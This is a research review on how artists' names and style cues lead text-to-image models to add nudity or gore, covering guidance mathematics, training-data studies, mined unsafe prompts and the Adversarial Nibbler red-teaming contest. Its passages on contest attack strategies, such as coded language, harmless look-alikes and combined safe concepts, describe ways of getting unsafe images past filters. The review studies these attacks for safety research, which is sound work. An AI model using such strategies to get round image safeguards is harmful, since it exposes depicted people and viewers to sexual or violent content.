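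The study is weak evidence of over-blocking. De Groote and Riccio describe no refused prompts, and none of the ten participants tried to make an artistic nude. One expected to be unable to make a picture of gay men kissing, but the model drew it. The study does show some self-censorship. A filmmaker who wanted to depict a religious figure respectfully avoided naming the figure because he feared the model would produce a caricature. Counting refusals would miss this because he never sent the prompt that worried him.

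Unwanted sexualisation was a bigger problem for these participants. In some pictures, the model gave a Māori woman bare shoulders and very little clothing. It drew gay men kissing as nude, magazine-style figures, but straight couples clothed. Another participant asked for gay men with ordinary bodies and kept getting bare, muscular ones, even after asking for full clothing. He got a clothed man by setting the scene in the mountains in winter. Ten people on one website can't show how common this is, but their experiences show that artists may want less nudity from a generator as well as more.

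### The case for strict limits

Supporters of strict limits can point to what people have already done with permissive tools. Furze (2025), in *OpenAI Has Improved Its Image Gen*, writes that open models based on Stable Diffusion have flooded the internet with AI-generated pornography, including deepfakes and sexual images of children. Responding to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Furze considers creativity a spurious reason for letting an image generator make violent and pornographic pictures. His post is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much of this material people made with style cues. But the harms he lists are real, and a provider has to design its service to account for the people who would cause them as well as for painters.

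The two kinds of mistake also do unequal harm. An illustrator who gets a refusal loses some time and perhaps a good picture, and can usually turn to another tool. Someone whose face appears in a sexual image may never get every copy taken down. If a provider can't reliably tell these requests apart, it makes sense to accept quite a few wrongful refusals to prevent one such image. The acceptable number depends on how often each mistake happens, which neither the 2024 study nor the 2026 one measured.

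Children are the clearest case for a strict rule. In a letter about non-consensual intimate images that is on US Senator Jeanne Shaheen's website, OpenAI said that its video generator Sora, since discontinued, used a classifier to predict whether a person in a video was under 18. If so, the service applied much stricter thresholds for sexual and violent content. An exception for art would be risky, even though naked cherubs are common in museums, because the model would have to judge both the age of a painted figure and whether the picture was sexual. A mistake could be a serious crime as well as a breach of policy.

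A strict standard could also help the artists in de Groote and Riccio's study, several of whom wanted the model to stop undressing people. A check on the finished picture could have caught some of those images if it looked for more than exposed genitals.

None of this justifies refusing to draw a museum because it contains a nude sculpture. That refusal protected no child and nobody's likeness. The stronger reasons for strict limits are to protect the person depicted and the viewer, and a list of forbidden words is a poor way to identify either. But a provider that relaxes its rules for painted nudes needs to know that the user is an adult, and needs an image check that can distinguish paintings from photographs and invented faces from real ones. Until it has both, blocking some legitimate art is defensible, though the provider should say openly that it does so. Schramowski and colleagues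 ask for the same openness from anyone who uses their safety method, because they recognise that similar techniques could be used for censorship.

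## Why a name or genre can bring nudity or gore with it

A painter's name can lead a model to generate nudity because the model learned the name from captioned paintings, and guidance can turn a moderate association between the name and nudity into a near certainty. Good evidence shows that training data shapes what a model generates, but the evidence about artists' names in particular is much thinner, and most of it comes from models released in 2022 and 2023.

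### How a name picks up a subject

Suppose a website shows a painting of a naked bather and captions it with a title, a date and the painter's name. The caption doesn't mention nudity, but during training it is the only description the network has of the image under the added noise. If the painter's name helps the network distinguish skin from cloth, the network estimates the noise more accurately, and training strengthens the connection. After enough such pictures, the model learns to associate the name with bare skin.

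*The Cow of Rembrandt* (Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti, 2025) points out that computer vision researchers have traditionally treated style and subject as independent, but diffusion models get no explicit information about the distinction.

The names of movements and genres can bring subjects into an image in the same way, usually harmlessly. Liu and Chilton (2021), in *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested 51 styles on VQGAN+CLIP, a system from before diffusion models became standard. Asking for the Baroque style produced ornate swirls and heavy mouldings whatever the subject, and asking for Neoclassicism produced pillars and drapery. The researchers had meant Baroque and Neoclassical painting, but the system also associated the words with furniture and buildings.

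The association is tied to the word, so the image can reflect a meaning the user didn't intend. Mola is a Latin American folk art with vivid colours, but it is also a kind of fish, and Liu and Chilton's mola pictures were mostly blue, with fish-like subjects. A style cue could bring in sexual content in the same way if its name is also used in a sexual sense online.

### A worked example of guidance

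The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of all training pictures are nudes, but that nudes make up 30% of the pictures captioned with a certain painter's name. Let p(x) be the probability that the model draws picture x without a prompt, and p(x|c) the probability that it draws x when the prompt is c, here the painter's name. Suppose also that guidance with scale s draws each picture with a probability proportional to

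p(x) × (p(x|c) / p(x))^s

The ratio in brackets is the factor by which the name changes the picture's probability. To simplify the arithmetic, this example divides pictures into nudes and all others. The name makes nudes 15 times as likely (30% ÷ 2%) and other pictures about 0.714 times as likely (70% ÷ 98%).

At s = 1, nudes get a weight of 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and other pictures get 0.98 × 0.714 = 0.7. The model therefore draws nudes 30% of the time, which matches the training pictures. At s = 2, nudes get 0.02 × 15² = 4.5 and other pictures get 0.98 × 0.714² = 0.5. Nudes now have 4.5 of a total weight of 5, or 90%.

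The same calculation works for other names:

| Nudes among pictures captioned with the name | Result at s = 1 | Result at s = 2 | Result at s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 38% | 77% |
| 2% (same as the average) | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Guidance increases nudity for any name whose pictures include more than the average 2% of nudes, and reduces it for any name whose pictures include fewer. A name can therefore have a large effect even if the painter didn't mostly paint nudes. In the second row, one in ten pictures with the painter's name is a nude, but at s = 3 about three-quarters of the results are.

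The table also suggests why adding a few words about clothing may not help. If those words cut the share of nudes from 30% to 10%, the share is still five times the average, so guidance still pushes towards nudity. Guidance starts to help only when the share falls below the average. This could explain why one participant in de Groote and Riccio's study failed to get a clothed man by asking for clothing directly, but then got one by asking for mountains in winter, since few winter mountain scenes contain nudes.

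The rule comes from the guidance formula. The logarithm of the expression above is

log p(x) + s × (log p(x|c) − log p(x))

This has the same form as the guidance formula, which starts from the unconditioned prediction and adds s times the change the prompt makes to it. The forms match because a diffusion model's noise estimate indicates the direction in which the log probability rises fastest.

Real samplers follow the rule only approximately. The expression describes finished pictures, but the sampler spends nearly all its time on noisy ones. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that combining the noisy versions of the two distributions does not give the noisy version of the combined distribution, so a bias enters at every step. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed that two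 standard samplers, DDPM and DDIM, give different results under guidance and that neither follows the rule exactly. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect and how quickly it can grow, but it cannot predict how many nudes a real model will produce. Many generators run at a scale of around 7, where the rule would make nearly every picture a nude even for the 10% name.

### Pornography and self-harm from internet aesthetics

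Liu and Chilton also gave an early report of the harmful version of this effect. In pilot runs, they combined ordinary subjects with internet aesthetics, and some of the pictures reminded them of pornography and self-harm. They describe the prompts as innocuous and say the model added these details without warning to the user. They left the pictures out of the paper.

Liu and Chilton made this observation in passing and don't report how many prompts they tried or how many pictures were disturbing. They give only two examples, one of which had a hostile emotion as its subject and so wasn't completely innocuous. They also don't compare the disturbing pictures with pictures of the same subjects made without the style cue, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the cue.

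The observation is still useful because VQGAN+CLIP didn't use the guidance formula. It adjusted a picture repeatedly until CLIP scored it as a close match to the prompt. Pushing hard for a close match may also exaggerate associations, but the unwanted content can't be unique to diffusion models.

The same system also produced grotesque bodies when asked for the High Renaissance style, probably for a different reason. Dramatic, muscular bodies are typical of that style, and the network tended to repeat patterns across the picture, so the images filled up with bulbous, connected limbs. The bodies were horrifying because the network drew them poorly, so a better generator could fix that while still associating the style with muscular bodies.

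### From training data to output

Schramowski and colleagues measured the same kind of association in both the training data and the generated pictures, using country names instead of style cues. They combined each of 50 country names with a neutral word for the human figure. Of the 100 pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data closest to the phrase for Japan, 90% showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across the 50 countries.

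They then generated 100 pictures per country, with the same settings each time, and used an automatic classifier to detect exposed genitals. Japan again had the highest share, at over 75%, compared with an average of 35%. The researchers had deliberately chosen an ambiguous phrase. Judging by web searches, they thought it could reasonably have produced lightly dressed people in charts of average body types, or even a national flag.

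The experiment concerns nationality, not style. The association it found is a sexual stereotype about Asian women, which the researchers describe as well documented in Western countries. The associations of a painter's name, by contrast, may reflect what the painter painted. But the model learns both associations from the same kind of evidence, so the result makes a similar effect for artists' names more plausible.

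It also shows the limits of the worked example. The average rose from 22% in the data to 35% in the generated pictures, as expected if guidance exaggerates associations. The share for Japan fell from 90% to somewhere above 75%, which the rule doesn't predict. Part of the reason may be that the data figure covers only the 100 pictures that CLIP matched most strongly to the phrase, which may contain more nudity than all the pictures with similar captions.

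A comparison between countries can't prove that the data caused the nudity. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this directly by training the same image model several times and changing only the training pictures. They generated 10,000 pictures with each version, nine-tenths of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe content. When 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 20.6% of the generated pictures were unsafe. That share rose to 25.5% when 5% of the training pictures were unsafe, and to 26.4% when 9.6% were.

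The proportion of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe pictures into two training sets, one of 1 million pictures and one of about 8 million. The model trained on the smaller set produced unsafe pictures 26.2% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the model trained on the larger one.

Nudity and sexual content varied most with the training data. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity or a wound looks like, while hatred and humiliation depend more on the context of a scene. If so, gore should depend on training pictures much as nudity does.

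In the same study, ordinary, safe prompts gave about 1% unsafe pictures however much unsafe material was in the training data. The study didn't separately examine prompts with a painter's name, which could belong with either the safe or the unsafe prompts. The model trained without any flagged pictures still produced 16.6% unsafe output, which the researchers attribute mainly to its ability to combine harmless elements into something unsafe. A name might therefore lead to nudity even if the model never saw a nude with that name in the caption.

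The experiment varied the share of unsafe pictures in the whole collection, not among the pictures with one painter's name. A more direct test would be to invent a painter, put the name in the captions of a few thousand pictures, and train several models, each with a different share of nudes among those pictures. That would show how strong an association has to be before it affects the output.

### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

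The most detailed evidence on artists' names comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared versions 1.5, 2.1 and XL of Stable Diffusion. They collected 1,334 prompts that were likely to produce unsafe pictures: 500 from 4chan, 404 from Lexica, 200 each from two collections of user prompts, and 30 made from templates. They generated ten pictures per prompt with each version, 40,020 in total. A prompt's unsafe score was the share of its ten pictures that Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged.

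The mean score, which is the share of pictures the checker flagged, was 0.209 for version 1.5, 0.144 for version 2.1 and 0.113 for XL, the newest of the three. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to filtering of the training data, though the developer, Stability AI, hadn't disclosed what filtering it did for XL.

The researchers' choice of prompts may exaggerate the improvement. From the two collections of user prompts, they took only prompts whose original picture had been flagged as unsafe. Those pictures probably came from early versions of Stable Diffusion, so those versions were known to fail on these prompts. A different model could score better on them without being safer overall.

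The averages also cover every kind of prompt, including many with explicit sexual words, so they don't measure the effect of style cues. Wu and colleagues looked at that effect in individual cases. Besides the low-poly example, they tested the name of a living artist whose drawings they describe as surreal and distorted. Version 1.5 produced nude women, and version 2.1 produced nudes and disturbing close-ups of faces. XL produced pencil pictures in the artist's style, without nudity or disturbing faces.

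In another case, a prompt combined the name of an artist known for erotic comics with the title of one of those comics, and the user asked for clothes to prevent nudity. Version 1.5 added none, version 2.1 added some but left the sensitive areas uncovered, and XL produced clothed figures that matched the prompt. This is weaker evidence about the artist's name because the comic's title can specify an erotic subject as well as a style.

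Wu and colleagues also checked whether XL's safer pictures still showed what the user had asked for. XL's pictures were safe and plausibly matched the prompt for all 29 prompts with implicit sexual wording, most of which related to art. But for 19 of the 21 prompts with explicit sexual words, its pictures matched only partly. Apparently XL could leave out the nudity without losing the style, but had to ignore part of the request when the sexual content was explicit.

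The score of 29 out of 29 needs some caution because the researchers were concentrating on prompts for which XL was safer than its predecessors, so the pictures were safe partly because of how the prompts were selected. The finding that the pictures also matched the prompts is more informative, but it depends on human judgement of what is plausible.

There is much less evidence about gore. *InGuard* (2026) describes the checker that produced the unsafe scores as a filter for sexual content, so the falling averages are weak evidence about violence. Wu and colleagues inspected pictures from the template prompts by hand and saw no clear improvement in violent, disturbing, hateful or political content from one version to the next, but those prompts asked for such content explicitly. The disturbing faces from version 2.1 are the closest thing in the study to gore caused by a style cue. The mechanism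 should work for gore as it does for nudity, but nobody seems to have measured how often a horror cue adds blood to an otherwise harmless scene.

### Newer models

Open models have not generally become safer, despite the improvement from version 1.5 to XL. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about 6 percentage points a year. Nudity stayed roughly flat, while hateful and self-harm content rose fastest. The researchers suggest that developers filter sexual material more carefully than other unsafe material, and that more capable models may produce more pictures that count as unsafe because they draw better.

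*InGuard* tested five recent open models on a set of user-written prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had collected from Lexica. An AI model judged how many of the resulting pictures were pornographic:

| Model | Pornographic pictures |
|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 16.49% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 12.77% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 4.26% |
| InternVL-U | 4.26% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 3.21% |

Prompts that people wrote for the first Stable Diffusion models still produce pornographic pictures on some current ones, but the rate varies about fivefold. Wu and colleagues found that many of these prompts contain art-related words. The results don't separate prompts with an artist's name from the rest, so they can't show whether names are still responsible.

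*ForceForget* tests names more directly, but on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. It used ten artists' names and a few suggestive phrases from Wu and colleagues' study as complete prompts. About 34% of the resulting pictures contained nudity, compared with 22% for 200 prompts that the paper called explicit. That label is misleading, since the researchers chose those prompts partly because an automatic score rated their wording as fairly harmless. The 34% combines results for names and suggestive phrases, so the figure for names alone could be higher or lower.

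### Entanglement or faithful rendering

Faithful rendering and entanglement could each explain why a painter's name produces nudes. In faithful rendering, the model has correctly learned that the painter usually painted nudes, and draws a typical example. Entanglement would bring the nudity even when the prompt asks for something else. Wu and colleagues favour entanglement for the two older versions of Stable Diffusion, which they think had linked certain art-related words to nudity only superficially.

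A prompt containing only a painter's name can't show whether a model has entangled the painter's style with their usual subject. The model has to choose some subject, and the usual one is a reasonable choice, so the 34% figure from *ForceForget* isn't evidence of entanglement. If half of a painter's works are nudes, a model that never draws one is safer but represents the painter less accurately.

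Prompts that specify something else are more useful:

| The prompt adds | Expected with faithful rendering | Expected with entanglement |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated object, such as a teapot | The object, in the painter's style | An unrequested figure, or no object |
| Clothed figures | Clothed figures, in the painter's style | Nudity despite the request |
| A second style | A mixture of the two styles | Nudes, with the second style weak or missing |

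The low-poly case fits the last row. Versions 1.5 and 2.1 left out the low-poly look and drew nudes, as we would expect from entanglement. But Wu and colleagues don't report whether those versions could draw low-poly pictures without the painter's name. If they couldn't, the missing look would show only that they hadn't learned the term. The failed request for clothes also suggests entanglement, though the erotic title in the prompt makes it hard to be sure.

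Ferrara and colleagues give examples of the first row, although they studied style in general and didn't measure nudity. They gave Stable Diffusion XL 16,000 prompts, which combined 80 everyday subjects with 50 artists and movements in four wordings. In one picture, of a carrot in the style of an early twentieth-century illustrator who mostly drew women, the model added a female figure beside the carrot. In another, it gave Rembrandt's style to a cow partly by dressing it in clothes. They suggest that a model may treat a subject as part of a style if the two appear together often enough.

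They also measured how well the model separated style from subject. A diffusion model of this kind uses cross-attention, which links each word of the prompt to areas of the picture. The researchers mapped the areas that responded most to the subject word and to the style word. They divided the overlap between these two areas by the total area they covered, then subtracted the result from the average overlap for other pairs of words in the prompt. A positive score means that the style and subject areas overlapped less than those of other word pairs did on average.

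The score was usually positive, so the model partly separated style from subject. It was highest for animals, at 0.43 for giraffes, and lowest for people, at 0.03. Rembrandt was the only artist with a negative average, at −0.07. The low score for people matters because a painter's usual human subjects are the most likely source of nudity.

These scores show where a word affected the picture but not how. A painter's name has to affect a figure for it to appear in the right style, so some overlap would occur even in a model that separated style and subject perfectly. The carrot is better evidence of entanglement because the prompt didn't mention a person. It also suggests that XL still had a milder form of the problem, despite its good results in Wu and colleagues' study.

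Guidance is a third possible explanation. In the worked example, a model that had learned the painter's work accurately would draw nudes 30% of the time at s = 1 and 90% at s = 2. The 90% rate isn't faithful to the painter's work, which contains far fewer nudes, but it doesn't require entanglement either. Researchers could check for this by counting nudes in the training pictures with the painter's name and then generating pictures at several guidance scales. If the share of nudes is close to the training share at s = 1 and rises with the scale, guidance is most likely exaggerating it.

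Entanglement seems the better explanation when versions 1.5 and 2.1 drew nudes despite other instructions, but faithful rendering may be enough to explain them when the prompt contained only a name. Most real cases probably involve some of each, plus exaggeration. A user can usually avoid nudity by describing a clothed subject if the model is rendering the painter faithfully, but if style and nudity are entangled, better wording may not work and someone may have to change the model.

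### Where a model stores style

If a model stored a painter's style in one place and nudity in another, developers might be able to remove the link between them without damaging either. Researchers have found that style is sometimes concentrated in a small part of a model, but this varies by model.

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) found a single cross-attention layer that controlled style in the Open-Journey model. The researchers gave that layer a generic prompt for a painting while the other layers received the original prompt. Knowledge of objects depended on a different layer, so it may be possible to separate style from objects.

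In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three newer models, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, which each consist of a series of processing blocks. For each artist, the researchers measured how much the name contributed to the picture in each block. They then replaced the name with a neutral placeholder in the blocks where it contributed most, and checked whether the style disappeared. In PixArt-α, replacing the name in four blocks was enough to remove the style for about 80% of the artists. Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's about twelve.

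Style can also be hard to separate from the rest of the picture. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) examined the style of lettering, such as the words on a road sign, in Stable Diffusion 3. At least seven layers influenced that style, and changing them also altered the background. Lettering is very different from painting, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model handles every kind of style separately from the rest of the image.

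Zarei and colleagues also located unsafe content, including nudity and gore, but they treated it as a separate category from artists' styles. They didn't test whether replacing a painter's name in a few blocks also removes nudity that the name brought in. Their method is well suited to testing this. If replacing the name in the blocks that carry the style also removed the nudity, the two would probably be stored together. If removing the nudity required changes to other blocks, engineers would have a better chance of removing either the style or the nudity while keeping the other.

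There also appears to be no published test on a current model that changes only the artist's name and counts how often nudity or gore appears. Such a test wouldn't be difficult with an open model. Researchers could write a few hundred prompts for ordinary scenes with clothed people and make three versions of each: one naming a painter known for nudes, one naming a painter from the same period who rarely painted them, and one saying only "a painter". Using the same starting noise for all three would reduce differences due to chance, and people could label the images without knowing which prompt produced them.

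A hosted service would be harder to test. Its checks may hide the images that contain nudity or gore, and a language model may rewrite the prompt before the image model receives it. A researcher who couldn't see the rewritten prompt wouldn't know whether the image model had added the nudity or the language model had written it into the prompt.

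## What collected user prompts and red-teaming show

No published test changes only the artist's name, so the evidence is less direct. It comes from prompt mining, the study of prompts that real users wrote, and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Both methods have uncovered many harmless-looking prompts that lead to prohibited images, and artists' names are common in those prompts. It is much harder to tell whether the names cause the images or just tend to accompany them.

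### Prompts collected from Lexica

The best-known collection is I2P, short for "inappropriate image prompts", which Schramowski and colleagues built to test Stable Diffusion 1.4. They wrote 26 search words and phrases to describe seven kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They entered each one on Lexica, which stored pictures that people had made on Stable Diffusion's official chat server, along with the prompts and settings. They collected the prompts behind up to 250 of the top results for each search, and had 4,703 prompts after removing duplicates.

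Lexica compares a search phrase with the pictures, not their prompts, so a search for nudity finds pictures that look like nudity, whatever the user typed. This makes I2P a good source of implicit prompts, because a prompt with no sexual words can still get in. However, most prompts entered the collection because they had already produced at least one picture resembling something unsafe. A high failure rate was therefore likely, and the results shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

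Schramowski and colleagues generated ten pictures per prompt, and their classifiers flagged 39% of the pictures as inappropriate, some of them wrongly. The share was highest for prompts from the "shocking" searches, at 52%, followed by violence at 43%, and was 35% for sexual content. The share also varied widely between prompts. Someone who tried 25 prompts from the collection could expect at least one to produce about 96% inappropriate pictures.

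The wording of the prompts rarely indicated that the images would be inappropriate. Google's Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity, rated only about 70 of the prompts (1.5%) as toxic. Even if every image from those 70 was inappropriate, refusing them would have lowered the overall share of inappropriate images only from 39% to about 38%.

The researchers also found a rank correlation of 0.22 between each prompt's toxicity and the share of its pictures that were inappropriate. A value of 1 would mean that the two measures put the prompts in the same order, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship between the orders. Squaring 0.22 gives about 0.05, so a prompt's place in one ranking accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

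These figures are good evidence against relying on a toxicity score, but they don't show that 98.5% of the prompts look innocent. Perspective was trained on comments from news sites and other forums, so it may give a low score to a politely worded request for a naked body. Quaye and colleagues later ran it on the prompts submitted to the Adversarial Nibbler contest, and it flagged about 0.3% of them. A second classifier, trained on Reddit posts, flagged 54% of the same prompts. Finding out how many I2P prompts contain a word that a provider might ban would require checking them against a word list.

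Schramowski and colleagues saw no apparent link between the most frequent words in I2P and inappropriate images, but this is a weak test of artists' names. A painter's name that leads to nudity has no particular reason to lead to hate symbols or drug use, so pooling seven kinds of content would hide much of its effect. Looking at frequent words also misses most artists, whose names each appear in only a few prompts. Wu and colleagues looked only for indirect sexual wording in their own prompt collections and found two groups, one of which was the names of artists known for painting bodies, particularly female nudes.

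### How often people use artists' names

*DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) should give a better idea of ordinary use, because nobody selected its contents for unsafe results. It contains 1.8 million different prompts and 14 million images from Stable Diffusion's chat server, mostly from people trying the model before its public release in August 2022. Automatic detectors rated only a small percentage as unsafe.

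That percentage isn't a reliable estimate either. The server's rules banned sexual and violent pictures, and its software blurred any that it recognised, so users had reasons not to ask for them. The detectors also made many errors. When Wang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 32% of the pictures flagged as sexual were sexual, and they estimated that the detector had caught only 30% of all the sexual pictures. These two errors roughly cancel out in a total, but the label on any single picture is unreliable, so using the labels to work out which artists' names lead to nudity would mostly measure the detector's mistakes.

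The same prompts are more useful for showing how people use names. McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024), in *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, compared them with two sets from Midjourney, another image generator, and counted the names of people in all three. They give each name's frequency as a share of the prompts that mention any name:

| Collection | Share with the most-used artist's name |
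|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | 9.58% |
| Midjourney, 2022 | 4.10% |
| Midjourney, 2023 | 0.51% |

In 2022, the ten artists named most often in prompts were mostly fantasy, comic and game illustrators. By late 2023, Midjourney's top ten included film directors, sculptors and an architect. McCormack and colleagues link this change to a broader group of users, since their 2023 sample had over 34,000 people, compared with fewer than 1,700 in the earlier Midjourney sample. The name of a popular portfolio site also dropped out of the ten most common phrases. Early guides to Stable Diffusion had recommended adding it to get better-looking pictures, but this was no longer necessary with newer models.

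A few illustrators therefore account for most of the artist names in a test built from 2022 prompts. Such a test could miss problems with the more varied names people use now, and could exaggerate the importance of a few names that people once used out of habit.

### The first round of Adversarial Nibbler

The first round of the contest ran from July to October 2023. Each contestant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model had made each one. If a picture looked harmful, the contestant could submit it and answer questions about the harm and the strategy. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted at least one picture. The contest's software saved every attempt, for a total of more than 10,000 pairs of prompts and pictures. Contestants submitted 1,518 pairs.

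Five trained raters then judged each submission. A contestant earned points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, with a bonus for variety. The scoring rewarded unusual prompts, so the results show what motivated people can find but don't measure how often safe-looking prompts produce unsafe pictures in normal use.

Many submissions did not achieve the contest's aim of pairing a safe prompt with an unsafe picture. If a prompt or picture counts as safe only when at least three raters said so, just over half of the submissions had a safe prompt. Counts from Quaye and colleagues imply that about 31% of all submissions also had an unsafe picture. Raters evidently recognized what much of the wording was meant to hide, but automatic text classifiers passed 504 of the 731 prompts that the raters had not accepted as safe.

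Contestants could choose more than one strategy from a list, and the raters later answered the same question:

| Strategy | Chosen by the contestant | Chosen by at least three raters |
|---|---|---|
| No concrete attack | 754 (50%) | 342 |
| Sensitive terms, such as race or religion | 360 (24%) | 265 |
| Something harmless that looks like something harmful | 210 (14%) | 87 |
| Safe ideas that are unsafe together | 164 (11%) | 1 |
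| Coded language or symbols | 147 (10%) | 336 |
| Something else | 88 (6%) | 355 |

The list didn't include artists or styles. "No concrete attack" meant that the contestant couldn't say why the model had failed. That could include failures caused by habitual use of a painter's name, but also failures with other causes, so style cues could have played a large or a small role in the 50%.

### Artists' names among the sexual failures

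The contest's most direct evidence about names comes from an analysis of which words went with which harms. Quaye and colleagues used a measure called pointwise mutual information. For a word w and a type of failure f, it is

log [ p(w and f) / (p(w) × p(f)) ]

where p(w) is the share of submissions that contain the word, p(f) is the share with that type of failure, and p(w and f) is the share with both. The result is zero if the word and the failure occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. The researchers used a normalised version, which divides this by −log p(w and f) so that the highest possible score is 1, and they left out words that appeared three times or fewer.

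In the ranking for sexually explicit images, 8 of the top 20 single words are parts of artists' names or professional names, and 11 of the top 20 pairs of neighbouring words contain an artist's name. Most of the remaining entries also describe how a picture should look, using terms for lighting, lenses and digital illustration, and very few refer to a body. In the ranking for violence, none of the top 20 words or pairs is an artist's name, and many describe ordinary things that resemble blood. The contest results therefore suggest a link between artists' names and nudity, but give no support for a similar link with gore.

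The link with nudity is striking but easy to overinterpret. Every submission was a picture that someone had already judged harmful, so the analysis compares sexual failures with other failures, not with harmless pictures. Suppose 550 of 1,000 submissions were sexual, and an artist's name appeared in 40 submissions, 36 of them sexual. Only 22 would be expected by chance, so the name would get a clearly positive score. But the score would be the same whether contestants had tried the name 50 times or 5,000 times. It would show that failures involving the name are usually sexual, but not how often the name leads to a failure.

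Many of the names also seem to have been used together. Two of the 11 pairs consist of the end of one artist's name and the beginning of another's, so people were listing artists one after another. If a prompt names three artists and the picture contains nudity, all three names are linked to the nudity. To limit the influence of the most active contestant, Quaye and colleagues repeatedly drew a random sample of 147 of that person's submissions. However, one person who kept reusing the same string of names could still have put several of them on the list.

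A further problem is that three of the artists on the list of pairs were also among the ten that people named most often in the 2022 Stable Diffusion prompts. Users often added such names for a polished finish, and they may have done so most often for pictures that were already likely to contain nudity, such as fantasy portraits of women. McCormack and colleagues found that women were the most common subject of the Midjourney pictures that users chose to enlarge in 2023, appearing in 22% of the automatic descriptions. They didn't check whether prompts with artists' names were more likely to feature women.

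An invented example shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 prompts ask for portraits of women, and that 10% of these produce nudity, compared with 1% of the other 700. Suppose also that users add a certain name to 60% of the portrait prompts and 10% of the other prompts, but that the name has no effect on the picture.

| | Portraits | Other prompts | Expected nudes | Share with nudity |
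|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the name | 180 | 70 | 18.7 | 7.5% |
| Without the name | 120 | 630 | 18.3 | 2.4% |

Prompts with the name would produce nudity three times as often, even though the name had no effect. Comparing portraits only with other portraits would remove the difference. Quaye and colleagues don't report such a comparison, and it would be hard to make with so few submissions.

Wu and colleagues' examples suggest that some of the names did produce nudity, as the mechanism in the previous section predicts. But a provider that treated every name on the contest's list as a trigger would probably include several popular illustrators whose names were only there for decoration.

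### Does better understanding raise the risk?

The contest tested models from 2022 and 2023. The most useful evidence on newer designs is the 2026 comparison by Leng and colleagues, in which five generators built on language models mostly produced more unsafe pictures than two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, partly because the diffusion models often returned garbled pictures when the wording was complicated.

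A test in Chinese supports this explanation. Leng and colleagues translated their long, descriptive prompts and ran them again. Both diffusion models returned no unsafe pictures, because they couldn't follow Chinese and drew something garbled or unrelated. Three of the newer generators, Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U, still produced unsafe pictures 18%, 20% and 24% of the time. They also tried a crude figure of speech for a run-down place. The diffusion models tried to draw the words literally, while Janus and VILA-U drew filthy, decaying surroundings.

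The prompts from Lexica and I2P are the most relevant to style cues because they contain the most art-related wording. Leng and colleagues tested these prompts further by adding a filter that removed pictures it flagged as unsafe, then measuring the remaining pictures with their usual classifier. They also repeated the original test, without the filter, using a different classifier.

| Generator | I2P, after filter | Lexica, after filter | I2P, second classifier | Lexica, second classifier |
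|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.9% | 7.3% | 10.7% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 2.0% | 3.4% | 4.7% | 21.6% |
| Bagel | 7.3% | 10.0% | 21.7% | 30.2% |
| Janus | 16.5% | 15.0% | 14.3% | 20.0% |
| Janus Pro | 12.1% | 12.2% | 14.4% | 31.4% |
| TokenFlow | 5.1% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 22.0% |
| VILA-U | 17.3% | 19.1% | 20.2% | 34.5% |

After filtering, both diffusion models still had lower rates than all five newer generators. Under the second classifier, however, TokenFlow did better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large on the I2P prompts, and Janus did slightly better than the Turbo version on the Lexica prompts. The usual classifier deserves more weight because it agreed with human judgements on 89% of a sample of 400 pictures, compared with 74% for the second. Still, the gap between the two designs is less consistent than Leng and colleagues suggest by calling the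 trend the same under both classifiers.

Rates also varied widely within the newer group. On the filtered I2P prompts, VILA-U's rate was more than three times TokenFlow's, and TokenFlow's was closer to the diffusion models' rates than to VILA-U's. The developers' choices of training data and methods may matter as much as the basic design. All five are openly available research models, so the results may not apply to commercial services such as ChatGPT, where the provider adds its own training and checks.

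Better understanding raises the risk when a prompt hints at something prohibited, because the model is more likely to recognize the hint. An ordinary style cue may not contain such a hint. A model that understands "fully clothed" and "low-poly" should follow those instructions better, as Stable Diffusion XL did in Wu and colleagues' examples, but it might also infer the painter's usual subject from the name. The 2026 comparison can't show whether better understanding makes ordinary style cues riskier, because Leng and colleagues chose the prompts because they produced unsafe results and didn't report prompts with artists' names separately.

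### Searches and reports from 2026

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* that automated searches still find harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe pictures, including on newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.

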